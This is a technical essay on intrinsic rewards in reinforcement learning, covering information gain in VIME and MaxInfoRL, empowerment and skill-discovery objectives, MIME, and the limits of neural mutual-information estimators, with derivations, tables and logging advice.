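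The slope has no upper limit. If the network predicts the next state with a fixed spread, the slope is proportional to the prediction error, so an error ten times as large produces a reward a hundred times as large. Random transitions keep producing errors, and the reward for them disappears only if σ goes to zero. That may not happen, because in most of the tasks the network trains on a pool of at most 100,000 recent transitions, and the evidence available to it stops growing once the pool is full.

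Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks that gave a reward of 1 only for success. The tasks were to get a car out of a valley, swing a pole upright, and move a running robot called HalfCheetah more than five units forward. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and the results are medians over ten random seeds. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal. Agents with a bonus for prediction error also did poorly, while VIME reached the goal in most cases. VIME also learned coordinated swimming in SwimmerGather, a harder task in which a two-link robot must collect apples and avoid bombs. Earlier methods with simple exploration had made no progress on that task.

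In one check, adding random noise to the reward did not help, so the improvement did not come merely from disturbing the learning process. In another, reversing the direction of the KL divergence made no significant difference. The two directions give nearly the same value when beliefs change little, and a single transition changes a trained network only slightly.

### What dividing by the median does

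Before using the KL divergence as a reward, VIME divides it by the average of the median KL divergences from a fixed number of recent trajectories. The raw value depends on the network's size and uncertainty, which makes it hard to choose the weight η in advance. After the division, the value for a typical transition is about 1 in any task. On the car task, VIME then worked for a wide range of η with three different learning algorithms, though a very large η made the agent neglect the task.

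But the median falls as the agent learns. If every raw reward and the median fall to a hundredth of their earlier size, dividing by the median gives the agent the same reward as before. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the divided rewards still have the same effect as rewards that fade, because "the variance of KL divergence converges to zero" once the network has learned everything. All transitions would then give the same reward, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another.

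The Gaussian mean example shows a gap in that argument. For large n, the reward for the nth observation is close to 1/(2n) times the square of a standard Gaussian variable. Its variance converges to zero, but its median, about 0.455/(2n), converges to zero as fast as its mean and standard deviation. After dividing by the median, the average reward is about 2.2 and the standard deviation about 3.1, at n = 100 and at n = 10,000. For the argument to hold, the variance divided by the square of the median would have to converge to zero, and here it does not.

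The division can therefore cancel the natural fading almost completely. It still preserves the order of the rewards at any one time, so an agent choosing between an action it has tried 100 times and one it has tried 10,000 times would expect about a hundred times as much intrinsic reward for the less familiar one. But the intrinsic reward no longer declines relative to the task reward. With η = 0.001 and an average of 2.2 per step, it comes to 1.1 over 500 steps, slightly more than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and it stays at that level. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent may do better by never reaching it.

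Dividing by the median can also create very large rewards. When the median has fallen to 0.000023, as it has in the example after 10,000 observations, an ordinary discovery of 0.35 nats earns a reward of about 15,000. The division would make even a bounded measure of information gain unbounded.

The published experiments do not compare VIME with and without the division, so they do not show how much the division matters in practice. It may matter little in short runs, where the network is still learning when training stops. For longer runs, a designer could reduce η over time or stop updating the divisor after an early phase. Either change would let the reward fade again but would add another setting to tune.

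### Evidence that the undivided reward fades

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the information gain from a transition converges to zero as data accumulate. Their proof covers environments in which the next state is an unknown function of state and action plus Gaussian noise. The main condition is that the agent's belief converges on the truth, which requires a prior that gives some weight to models close to the real environment. They also show that each policy's value with the information-gain bonus included converges to its value on the task alone. Neither result applies to a reward that is divided by its own recent median.

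The decline may be slow. For a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, a common kind of smooth model, Caron and colleagues derive a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the true function is. With α = 2, cutting the rate to a tenth takes a thousand times as much data when d = 2 and a million times as much when d = 8. These figures are for data collected without any plan, and an agent that seeks out informative transitions may do better. Still, if a designer relies on fading alone in a task with many dimensions, training may end before the reward has faded.

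The experiments used Mountain Car, the task of escaping from a valley, with noise added to the car's movements. The noise was the same everywhere in one version, and stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley in the other. An ensemble of networks learned to predict the next state, and the agent used the disagreement among them as its estimate of expected information gain. While a random policy gathered data, this estimate fell towards zero in both versions, but prediction error and the entropy of the prediction levelled off well above zero.

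Caron and colleagues then let an agent plan in its learned model by simulating ten possible futures of 100 steps each. The table shows in how many of 20 runs the agent solved the task within 1,000 steps.

| Intrinsic reward | Even noise | Noise that depends on the state |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 | 18 |
| Entropy of the forecast | 10 | 8 |

Both agents in the table planned in the same way, so the difference in their results comes from the reward. This supports the idea that subtracting irreducible noise improves exploration, at least on this small task. But an agent given the same information-gain reward without planning ahead never solved the even-noise version within 1,000 steps. In four simulated mazes, planning without the intrinsic reward also helped little, and combining the two worked best.

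VIME was a baseline in another of their tests, a chain of 50 states with a reward of 1 at the far end and 0.001 at the near end. All three planning agents outperformed it. They differed from VIME both in planning and in how they calculated the reward, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the median division.

### Weighing information gain against the task reward

Even a reward that fades needs a weight while it lasts. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, adjust that weight automatically. Their intrinsic reward adds up, over every number the model predicts,

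ln(1 + model variance/noise variance).

The model variance is the disagreement among an ensemble of networks, and the noise variance is the uncertainty that more data would not remove. For a Gaussian belief, the exact information gain is half this sum, but the weight absorbs the factor of one half.

The logarithm slows the growth of the reward but does not stop it. If the designer fixes the noise variance and the predictions have a limited range, the reward has an upper bound. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a model variance of at most 1, each predicted number contributes at most ln 101 ≈ 4.6 nats. The largest robot tested, a simulated humanoid, has 67 state variables, and the model also predicts the task reward, so the sum could reach about 314 nats. The proof that the learning rule converges assumes a bounded model variance, so the designer has to ensure that it is bounded.

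Sukhija and colleagues adjust the weight by comparing the current policy with a copy that follows it with a delay. The weight rises when the current policy's expected information gain is lower than the copy's in the same states, and falls when it is higher. They first considered requiring a minimum information gain, but no single minimum suits every task, because the gain depends on the model.

Unlike VIME's division, this does not scale the shrunken reward back up when the model has learned almost everything about the environment. Both policies then expect gains close to zero, so the difference between those gains is also close to zero, and plain gradient steps hardly change the weight. Optimisers that rescale their own steps could weaken this effect.

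The tests compared several ways of combining the two rewards, all built on the Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) algorithm and run with five random seeds each. One baseline added a normalised intrinsic reward to the task reward. Two others used only an intrinsic reward for the first quarter of training and only the task reward after that. A fourth tuned its weight automatically, while requiring the agent to do at least as well on the task as one trained on the task reward alone.

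The hardest tests penalized the agent for large actions, which encourages it to do nothing. Plain SAC struggled with this on two of the three tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking. The fourth baseline quickly reduced the weight on its exploration bonus to zero and stopped exploring, so protecting the task reward too strictly can remove the bonus before the agent has explored enough. The agents that explored first did better, but only after the experimenters had tuned the length of the exploration phase by hand. MaxInfoRL did best and didn't need that tuning. On the third task, swinging up a pendulum, it succeeded within 10,000 steps.

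MaxInfoRL must train an ensemble of models solely to calculate the reward and must also keep the second policy. It learned slightly more slowly than plain SAC when a humanoid robot only had to stand still, a task that takes little exploration.

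## Empowerment and skill-discovery rewards: what limits them and what inflates them

Empowerment and skill-discovery rewards are the mutual information between the agent's choice of action or skill label and a state that follows. They measure how reliably the agent can bring about different outcomes, so an agent that has learned to do this keeps earning them at every step, whereas information gain normally fades once the agent knows its environment. A finite list of choices limits the average reward, but when the choice is continuous, the reward depends on how precisely the outcome reveals that choice.

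### A continuous action with noise

Belikov's example of a Gaussian action plus Gaussian noise can be written S′ = A + ε. The two are independent, so the variance of the next state is the sum of their variances, σₐ² for the action and σₙ² for the noise. A Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½·ln(2πe·v), so

I(A;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

= ½·ln[2πe(σₐ² + σₙ²)] − ½·ln(2πe·σₙ²)

= ½·ln(1 + σₐ²/σₙ²).

Among action distributions with a given variance, a Gaussian conveys the most information through Gaussian noise, so the formula gives the agent's empowerment when the action variance is limited.

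| Standard deviation of the noise | Nats when actions have standard deviation 1 | Nats when actions have standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

Less noise and larger actions both raise the value, but only larger actions take the agent to more distant positions. On a robot, larger actions may just mean more violent movements.

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) adapt empowerment to neural networks and note the problem of growing actions. Their algorithm searches for the action distribution that maximises a lower bound on the mutual information, and they warn that with Gaussian models "the variances can diverge". They therefore limit the entropy of the actions, which for a Gaussian action amounts to limiting the variance. The entropy limit also caps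 the mutual information if the actions are discrete, as in the network they use to infer actions from states, but not if they are continuous.

### What the remedies make the reward depend on

With Belikov's remedies, a limit on the actions and added noise, the reward still depends on the ratio of action size to noise. An agent that picks its actions uniformly between −1 and 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, gets about 3.9 nats. Halving the noise would add 0.69 nats without making the agent any more capable.

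It also matters where the designer adds the noise, and observation noise is the better choice for measuring control. Suppose the state responds to actions with strength g, which is large where the agent moves freely and small where something holds it back. With noise on the observation, S′ = g·A + ε, and the mutual information is ½·ln(1 + g²σₐ²/σₙ²). The agent then earns more reward where its actions have more effect, as empowerment is meant to ensure. With noise on the action and an exact sensor, S′ = g·(A + ε). Here g scales the action and the noise equally and cancels out of the mutual information, so an agent that can barely move gets the same reward as one that moves freely.

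Even then, the amount of noise can determine which situation the agent prefers. For example, the agent might control one coordinate at full strength (g = 1) in one place and two coordinates at a tenth of that strength in another, each through its own action with standard deviation 1.

| Standard deviation of the observation noise | One coordinate at full strength, nats | Two coordinates at a tenth, nats |
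|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.62 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.21 |

With coarse observations the agent prefers strong control of one coordinate, and with fine observations it prefers weak control of two. Once the noise is small, each tenfold cut adds about 2.3 nats per controlled coordinate, so the reward depends more and more on how many coordinates the agent controls and less on how well it controls them. Choosing the noise level therefore means choosing which differences in outcome should count. For a robot that has to cross a room, noise of a centimetre is probably a better choice than a micrometre.

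### Finite empowerment for useless control

If an agent has a finite set of n actions, its empowerment over k steps is at most k·ln n nats, so no added noise is needed to keep empowerment finite. Belikov describes a robot that can write in a notebook at every step. Because the notebook records every choice, the robot reaches the maximum by filling it with random symbols. With two symbols and 100 steps, the maximum is 69 nats. A longer planning horizon raises the maximum in proportion, but the robot still only writes random symbols.

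The same thing happens with any object that has many settings and responds reliably, such as a switch that an agent flips forever. The reward favours the wrong behaviour, and neither limiting the range of actions nor adding noise fixes this in general. Belikov thinks designers probably cannot solve the problem within the agent and suggests changing the environment so that each action uses energy. An agent that runs low would lose precise control of its movements, which would reduce its empowerment and give it a reason to leave the switch and find somewhere to recharge. He proposes this as an experiment and reports no results yet. The idea also requires the ability to alter the environment, which is easier in simulation than with a real robot.

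### The skill-discovery reward

Skill discovery starts from the mutual information between the label z and the states that the agent visits:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)].

Replacing the unknown p(z|s) with the estimate q of a trained network, usually called the discriminator, gives the reward

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

With K equally likely labels, p(z) is 1/K and the reward is ln(K·q), where q is the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct label. The reward is zero when q is 1/K, which is chance level, and reaches its maximum of ln K, or 3.91 nats for 50 skills, when q is 1.

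Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, estimate how many skills the discriminator can tell apart by raising e to the average reward, measured in nats. An average of 3.4 nats corresponds to about 30 skills and 4.5 nats to about 90. Tripling the number of skills adds only 1.1 nats, so an agent can learn many more skills while its reward curve looks nearly flat.

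The reward has no lower limit, and in practice its average can fall well below zero. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the method of *Diversity is All You Need* for 10 million steps on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With ten skills, the average reward was −0.8 nats, even though the discriminator's best guess was right about 81% of the time. With 1,000 skills, the average was −16.8 nats, and the maximum possible was 6.9.

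An accurate discriminator can still produce a negative average reward if it is very confident when it is wrong. For example, with ten equally likely skills, a discriminator might give the true skill a probability of 1 in 80% of states and one in a million in the rest. The average reward is then 0.8 × 2.30 − 0.2 × 11.51 = −0.46 nats, whereas giving every skill equal probability would yield zero. Negative rewards can also distort behaviour. A robot whose episode ends when it falls over can avoid further losses by falling early.

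Choi and colleagues reduced the problem by relabelling experience. After an episode, they draw a label from the discriminator's prediction for the final state and train the policy as though it had been pursuing that label. This raised the average from −8.9 to 3.4 nats for a simulated humanoid with 1,000 skills, but only from −16.8 to −10.9 for Ant. A simpler safeguard is to mix 1% of the uniform distribution into the discriminator's prediction before taking the logarithm. No reward can then fall below ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6 nats, and the maximum for 50 skills drops by only 0.01.

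### Continuous skills and the predicted spread

Some methods use a vector of continuous numbers as the label, so that similar labels can produce similar behaviour. The discriminator then predicts a Gaussian distribution for each coordinate of z, with mean m and spread τ. If the designer draws the coordinate evenly from −1 to 1, its reward is

r = ln 2 − ½·ln(2πτ²) − (z − m)²/(2τ²).

When the prediction is exactly right, the reward is −0.23 − ln τ, which is 2.1 nats for τ = 0.1, 4.4 for τ = 0.01 and 6.7 for τ = 0.001. If the network learns τ, the reward has no upper limit, because the network makes τ smaller as its errors shrink, and the agent can shrink those errors by repeating each skill more exactly. Noise would eventually stop this, as it does for the noisy action, but a deterministic simulator has none.

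The agent can earn more reward without going far. Belikov gives the example of an agent that starts at the centre of a circle and can sense its position. It can assign each skill a direction and take one small step that way, dividing the circle into thin slices while staying near the start. Suppose the sensor has an error of 1 mm. Fifty skills spaced 6 mm apart fit on a circle with a radius of less than 5 cm, and a good discriminator could identify them almost perfectly. The reward would stop at 3.91 nats with discrete labels, but with a continuous label and a learned spread it would keep rising as the sensor became more accurate.

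Fixing τ caps the reward. If the mean is simply the agent's position and z is a target position, the agent can change the reward only through its squared distance to the target. Choi and colleagues point out that this is the usual objective for training an agent to reach goals, so goal-reaching is a special case of the skill-discovery objective. The reward is stable because the discriminator no longer changes during training, but it may be far below the true mutual information. The choice of τ also sets the penalty for missing a target. A miss of 0.5 lowers the reward by 12.5 nats if τ is 0.1 and by about 0.1 nats if τ is 1.

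However, a learned spread can help the agent learn faster. Choi and colleagues simulated a point in a plane where random forces disturbed one coordinate. The network learned a spread of 0.37 for the undisturbed coordinate and 1.65 for the disturbed one, so errors that the agent could avoid counted for more. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent learned to reach goals along an undisturbed coordinate faster than with a fixed spread. Setting a minimum for the learned spread should preserve much of this benefit and still cap the reward. With a minimum of 0.05, each coordinate could yield at most 2.8 nats.

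They also compared fixed and learned spreads on three simulated robots, using labels with five coordinates. Across the variants they list, the average reward stayed between −0.6 and 0.9 nats with a fixed spread and ranged from −18.5 to 5.9 nats with a learned one. The learned spread did best with spectral normalisation, which keeps the discriminator's output from changing too sharply between similar states.

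These averages are a poor guide to the quality of the skills. Choi and colleagues tested quality by recording a robot moving at various velocities and using the discriminator to choose the label that best matched each recording. They then measured the squared error in velocity when the policy followed that label. On the running robot HalfCheetah, two variants with a learned spread had nearly equal average rewards, 5.86 and 5.80 nats, but errors of 0.60 and 1.35. On Ant, the variant with an average reward of −18.5 nats had the smallest error of any with a Gaussian discriminator. This difference is not small, which matters because the learning curves average only three runs.

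*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) adopts the fixed spread and also learns which goals to set. Learning the goals could make the objective unbounded again, because the −log p(z) term grows as the range of goals widens, but the environment now limits that range. Goals far beyond the agent's reach incur squared-distance penalties that soon outweigh the term's logarithmic growth.

### When a bounded skill reward stops encouraging exploration

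With discrete skill labels, the usual criticism is that the reward is capped. Once the discriminator can identify every skill with certainty, the agent receives the maximum reward of ln K at every step, where K is the number of skills. Moving ten times as far from the start under each skill would not increase it. Methods such as METRA address this limit by rewarding the distance between states.

Exploring can even lower the reward, which gives the agent a reason to stay in states it has already visited. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) compares the rewards in familiar and unfamiliar states. In a familiar state that only one skill visits, the reward approaches ln K. In a state that no skill has visited, the true probability of each label is undefined. If the discriminator assigns equal probabilities there, the reward is zero. If it has an extra class for unfamiliar states and gives every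 real label zero probability, the reward is minus infinity.

The same work found this pattern in simulated mazes, where the skills learned by the methods of the time covered only a small part of the space. To fix this, it separated exploration from skill learning. The first stage collects states from across the maze, the second groups them into skills, and the third trains a policy to reach each group. This improved coverage, but the skills can extend only as far as the exploration stage reached. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) still described the preference for known states as an inherent problem of this family of methods.

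*Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that also have a task. The skill reward, weighted by η, arrives at every step, while the task reward may arrive only on success. A policy that moves from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one immediately loses η ln K in weighted skill reward, and its task return stays the same until it finds something useful. If η is large enough, learning therefore pushes the agent back to familiar states.

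Suppose an agent with 50 skills and a discount factor of 0.99 spends 20 steps crossing unfamiliar ground, where it earns no intrinsic reward, and then returns to earning 3.91 nats per step. The detour lowers its discounted intrinsic return by 71 nats. A task reward of 1 at the end of those 20 steps has a present value of 0.82, so the trip is worthwhile only if η, the weight on the intrinsic reward, is below about 0.011. If the agent doesn't already know the task reward is there, the detour looks like a pure loss at any positive weight.

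The argument depends on how the discriminator classifies states it has never seen. A discriminator that has learned to associate one skill with walking east may generalise well enough to recognise the same skill much further east, in which case exploring there neither lowers nor raises the agent's reward.

*Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* also considers the reverse form of the same mutual information, where the reward is log q(s|z) − log p(s). Here q predicts the states that a skill visits, and p(s) describes the states that the policy visits overall. The agent gets the most reward in states that are rare but still predictable from its experience, which tend to be slight variations on familiar states. The ln K limit also applies to this form, but only when the probabilities are exact, not when separate networks estimate them.

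The paper's solution groups human demonstrations into distinct patterns, trains a policy to imitate each pattern, and then improves the policy by trial and error using only the task reward, without a mutual-information reward. On simulated manipulation tasks, this produced more varied movements than ordinary reinforcement learning, with an average distance between trajectories of 26.4 compared with 10.5. However, the experiments did not include an agent trained on the sum of task and skill rewards, so the explanation of the conflict rests on the mathematics and on earlier experiments such as the mazes. The solution also needs demonstrations, which a designer exploring a new environment may not have.

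### More labels, or a bonus for uncertainty

Adding labels raises ln K, and in a small discrete world it can give the agent a reason to spread out. Strouse and colleagues tested agents in a grid of four connected rooms with 103 possible final states. They provided 128 labels and gave the discriminator only the final state of each episode. An agent would have to use all 103 states to earn the maximum reward, ln 103 = 4.63 nats. But agents with only the skill reward never exceeded about 30 skills and hardly left the first room. Their reward was well below the maximum, but every new state initially lowered it.

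In a continuous world, more labels may not help even in principle because, as Belikov notes, they may only divide the same space more finely. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, beyond some number, additional labels only duplicate existing skills, while some policies that would be best for a later task are still missing. If 100 labels produce 50 distinct behaviours, each shared by two labels, the reward is ln(100/2) = 3.91 nats, the same as for 50 labels without duplicates. They also show that the average state distribution of the skills is the best starting point for adapting to the worst-case later task, under an idealised model of how the agent adapts.

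Strouse and colleagues addressed the penalty for new states by training several discriminators instead of one. In a new state, the discriminators' predictions differ because they have had too little training data. In a familiar state where two skills overlap, the predictions are similar, but each is uncertain about the label. The agent receives a bonus for disagreement between the predictions, which fades as they converge. The bonus equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. This is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, so by the mixture bound it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of discriminators, which is 0.69 nats for the two used in the grid and 3.69 nats for the 40 used in Atari games.

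In the four rooms, the disagreement bonus roughly tripled the number of skills, and the best runs reached about 90. A simple bonus for rarely visited states worked about as well. The plotted results come from the best 10 of 20 runs for each method, so they probably overstate how well every method performed. In 57 Atari games, where counting states is impractical, the disagreement bonus increased the number of skills, but a popular novelty bonus called random network distillation did not. The disagreement bonus also slowed learning somewhat and required extra discriminators and a separate value estimate.

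### What to log

For empowerment with continuous actions, a common reward is log q(a|s,s′) − log π(a|s), where q infers the action from the states before and after it. Logging the two terms separately shows which one is making the reward grow. In the noisy-action example with small noise, doubling the size of the actions raises the average of −log π by 0.69 nats and leaves the average of log q almost unchanged. Halving the noise instead raises the average of log q by about 0.69 nats and leaves the average of −log π unchanged.

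| What the log shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Action magnitude and −log π(a\|s) rise together | The agent is earning more by making its actions larger |
| The spread predicted for the action falls while action magnitude stays the same | The next state reveals the action more precisely |
| The spread predicted for a continuous skill keeps falling | The discriminator is making finer distinctions between skills |
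| The average discrete-skill reward stays at ln K | The agent has used up the reward |
| The average stays well below ln K | Skills overlap, or the discriminator has not learned the new states |
| The average falls below zero | The discriminator is making confident mistakes |

When the average reward stays well below ln K, a designer can freeze the policy and train the discriminator on fresh episodes from it. If the reward rises, the discriminator had too little data. If it doesn't, the skills probably overlap and the policy has to change.

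None of these quantities shows whether the agent is reaching new places, so the log should also include a measure of coverage that does not depend on the discriminator, such as the number of different cells visited in a maze or the area of ground a walking robot has crossed. A skill reward that holds steady at ln K is not a problem while coverage grows. If coverage has also stopped growing, raising η will only strengthen the agent's preference for places it has already visited.

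## World models and estimators trained to raise mutual information

Many intrinsic rewards depend on a network that keeps learning while the agent acts. If the designer trains that network to raise mutual information, the reward can change greatly even if the agent's behavior stays the same. In the exploration method MIME, this training probably makes the reward nearly the same everywhere. The reward can reach any size in methods that use a neural estimate of mutual information as the reward.

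### From mutual information to reconstruction error

Xu and colleagues designed MIME to fix a weakness of prediction-error rewards. When an agent walks from one room of a game into the next, the whole picture changes at once. Such jumps are hard for networks to learn, so the prediction error at the doorway stays high and the agent keeps going back there. MIME's world model avoids this by taking the current state s and action a and producing an output M that should represent s well, instead of predicting the next state.

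The objective is the mutual information between the model's input and its output,

I = E[KL(P(M|s,a)‖P(M))],

where P(M|s,a) is the distribution of the output for one input and P(M) is its distribution over all inputs. The model learns to raise this quantity and the policy learns to lower it, which should send the agent to states that the model represents badly. On a single step, the agent's reward is minus the log ratio:

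r = −ln P(M|s,a) + ln P(M).

Xu and colleagues could not compute P(M) in practice, so they dropped the second term. They then assumed that the remaining distribution is Gaussian and that the model tries to reproduce its input. With a fixed spread, the reward becomes, up to a constant and a scale factor, the squared reconstruction error:

r = ‖M(s,a) − s‖².

The missing term would have changed the agent's behaviour, because ln P(M) is lowest for rare outputs and so the full reward is lower for unusual states. If one output occurs half the time and another once in a thousand times, the reward for the rare one is 6.2 nats lower, other things being equal. An agent could also minimise the mutual information by standing still, since an input that never varies has zero entropy. Reconstruction error has neither problem, because it shrinks in states the agent visits all the time. The experiments with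 MIME therefore test reconstruction error as a sign of novelty, not the minimisation of mutual information.

The change also affects the size of the reward. The mutual information that the model maximises has no upper bound when the states are continuous, but the agent's reward is the negative of this quantity, so the reward falls as the mutual information grows. The squared error cannot fall below zero, and it has an upper limit if the states and the model's outputs have a limited range. The limit is 7,056 for an 84 by 84 image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

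### Why the reward goes flat

A model that copies its input exactly maximizes its objective, and for a continuous state that maximum is infinite. Its reconstruction error is zero for every observation, including ones it has never seen. Xu and colleagues describe this limitation, which means that the model can become so good at its task that no error remains to guide the agent.

Suppose the error is 0.01 in a room the agent has visited a thousand times and 1.00 in a new one. The agent has a strong reason to enter the new room. Once the model has learned to copy, the error might be about 0.001 in both rooms. Raising the weight η doesn't restore the difference, because it multiplies both rewards by the same number.

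A designer who watches only for exploding rewards would miss this failure, because the average reward falls just as it does when the agent has explored everything. To tell the two cases apart, the designer can keep a fixed set of observations that the agent has never met, such as saved images from a later level, and compute the reward on them at intervals. If the error on these images stays well above the error on familiar ones, the reward still distinguishes new from old. If the two errors converge before the agent reaches that level, the model is probably copying its input.

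As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a layer with far fewer units than the input has dimensions. Twenty numbers cannot carry 7,056 independent pixel values, so the network must rely on regularities in the images it has seen, and it reconstructs other kinds of images less well. They report that in practice a network with such a layer does not learn to copy and that its reward remains useful.

The layer's width is then another setting to tune. If the layer is too wide, the network may copy new images as well as familiar ones. A layer that is too narrow keeps the error high in detailed states even after they become familiar, so the agent earns reward for looking at detail. A screen of pure static would be particularly hard for a model that reconstructs pixels, because no narrow layer can reproduce it however often the agent looks at it.

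Some of MIME's own networks had no narrow layer. In the two simplest experiments, the model received two or three coordinates and a two-dimensional velocity, and its hidden layer had 32 units, more than enough to copy the coordinates exactly.

### What the MIME experiments tested

The MIME agent took 21,150 steps to reach the one rewarded spot in the empty plane, close to the prediction-error agent's 22,919. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 8% difference could easily be chance. The agents learned from batches of 5,000 steps, so the MIME agent got there after about four batches, probably before its model had learned to copy.

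In a second experiment, a circular boundary teleported the agent between two flat surfaces a thousand units apart. Over five million steps, the boundary attracted both intrinsically rewarded agents, but the prediction-error agent stayed there much longer.

The larger tests compared MIME with prediction error and random network distillation (RND) on three games, with three random seeds each. RND rewards the agent for errors in predicting the output of a network whose random weights never change. In *Gravitar*, a space game with sparse rewards, all the methods performed about equally. In *Doom*, the MIME and RND agents escaped the television that trapped the prediction-error agent. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the prediction-error agent scored only 400 points because it got stuck at the boundary between the first two rooms.

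Xu and colleagues tried two versions of MIME in these games, both of which measured the error on 512 features computed by a fixed random network. The first version took these features as input and reconstructed them. It scored 2,500 in *Montezuma's Revenge* and then kept returning from the third room to the second, where the game gives a large reward for coming back. The second version predicted the features from raw pixels and did somewhat better than RND. It cannot succeed by copying, because its input differs from its target, and it closely resembles RND, so its score is weak evidence that MIME can avoid the copying problem.

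Xu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the missing upper bound. They could have trained the same model with a bounded and an unbounded objective, or with a wide and a narrow layer, and compared the rewards on unseen observations. The case for the narrow layer rests on their remark that it works in practice.

### Estimating mutual information with a network

Other methods pay the agent for high mutual information between two things it observes, such as the positions of its hand and of an object. The agent has samples of both but doesn't know their probabilities. Many estimators get around this with the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which holds for any function T for which both averages are finite:

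KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T].

T gives each outcome a score. The right-hand side is large when outcomes common under P score high and outcomes common under Q score low. For the fair coin P and the forecast Q that gives tails probability 0.1, the divergence is 0.511 nats. Scoring heads 0 and tails 1 gives 0.5 − ln(0.9 + 0.1e) = 0.341 nats, which is too low. Keeping heads at 0 and raising the tails score to 2.197 gives the exact value, 0.511 nats.

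The bound holds because the gap between the two sides of the inequality is KL(P‖G), which is never negative. Here G is the distribution made by multiplying Q's probabilities by e^T and rescaling them to add up to one. The gap is zero when G equals P, which happens when T is ln(P/Q) plus any constant.

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, known as MINE, use a neural network for T. To estimate the mutual information between X and Y, they take N observed pairs as samples of P. They then shuffle the y values among the pairs, which breaks the link between x and y and gives samples of Q. The estimate is

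(1/N)·Σ T(xᵢ,yᵢ) − ln[(1/N)·Σ exp T(xᵢ,ỹᵢ)],

where ỹ stands for the shuffled values. Training adjusts the scoring network to make this estimate as large as possible.

### How the estimate can grow without limit

The Donsker–Varadhan bound holds for true averages, and MINE replaces them with averages over samples. Suppose no shuffled pair happens to be one of the observed pairs, which is almost certain with continuous data if the shuffle moves every value. A large enough network can then learn to give every observed pair a score of c and every shuffled pair a score of 0. The estimate is

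c − ln(e⁰) = c.

The formula doesn't limit c. If X and Y were two unrelated streams of random numbers, their true mutual information would be zero, but the network's estimate could be 10 nats or 10,000. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* uses the same construction to show why the sampled bound is unreliable.

The estimate stays bounded if one of the 128 shuffled pairs is also an observed pair. That pair scores c as well, so the estimate becomes c − ln[(127 + e^c)/128], which approaches ln 128 = 4.85 nats as c increases and never exceeds it. Random shuffling does not guarantee such an overlap, because about 37% of shuffles leave no value in its original place. Averaging e^T over all N² combinations of x and y, including the observed pairs, ensures an overlap and limits the estimate to ln N for any scoring network.

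Limiting the scores also works, but only if the designer limits them in both terms. The SMILE estimator restricts T to the range from −τ to τ in the shuffled term alone. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, point out that this formula is still unbounded as a training objective, because a network that ignores its input and always outputs c gets c from the first term and loses at most τ in the second. They therefore train SMILE's network on a different objective and use the formula only to compute the estimate. If T is restricted in both terms, the estimate cannot exceed 2τ, or 10 nats for τ = 5.

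### InfoNCE and the log N limit

InfoNCE is the estimator behind the log K limit on the reward in *Curiosity in Hindsight*. With f as the scoring network and N candidate partners for each x, the estimate is

ln N + (1/N)·Σᵢ ln[exp f(xᵢ,yᵢ)/Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ,yⱼ)].

The estimate is therefore limited to ln N, where N is the number of candidates. This keeps the objective bounded, but an estimate at the limit can't reflect any further increase in the true mutual information. With 128 candidates, an agent gets at most 4.85 nats on average whether the true mutual information is 10 nats or 100, and doubling the number of candidates raises this limit by only 0.69 nats.

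The scoring network may also stop learning early. Ozair and colleagues explain that in a scene with many objects, tracking a few is enough to pick the true next frame out of a random set, so training does little to make the network represent the others.

A better formula cannot remove the limit entirely. *Formal Limitations* proves that any trustworthy lower bound on KL divergence computed from N samples will almost never exceed ln N. A bound is trustworthy if it is below the true value with high probability, whatever the distributions are.

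For any P and Q, the proof replaces Q with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The divergence of P from this mixture is at most ln N (the mixture bound). But N draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of including none from P, and the sample is then indistinguishable from a sample from Q. A method that must not overestimate the divergence from the mixture therefore cannot report more than ln N for Q either, even if the true divergence from Q is much larger.

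For mutual information, the paper proves a slightly looser version. If a method's lower bound from N samples is correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution, then the bound is at most 2·ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability. That limit is 32.6 nats for a million samples, and a bound of 100 nats would need about 4 × 10²⁰ samples. The paper also finds an error in Belghazi and colleagues' proof that MINE needs only a modest number of samples.

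The theorem limits what a method can guarantee, so an estimator without guarantees may still produce larger values. *Formal Limitations* compared several estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, using 128 fresh samples at each training step. The paper lists InfoNCE as CPC, after contrastive predictive coding, the representation-learning method trained with it.

| Estimator | True value 4.13 nats | True value 18.41 nats | True value 106.29 nats |
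|---|---|---|---|
| Donsker–Varadhan | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of entropies | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

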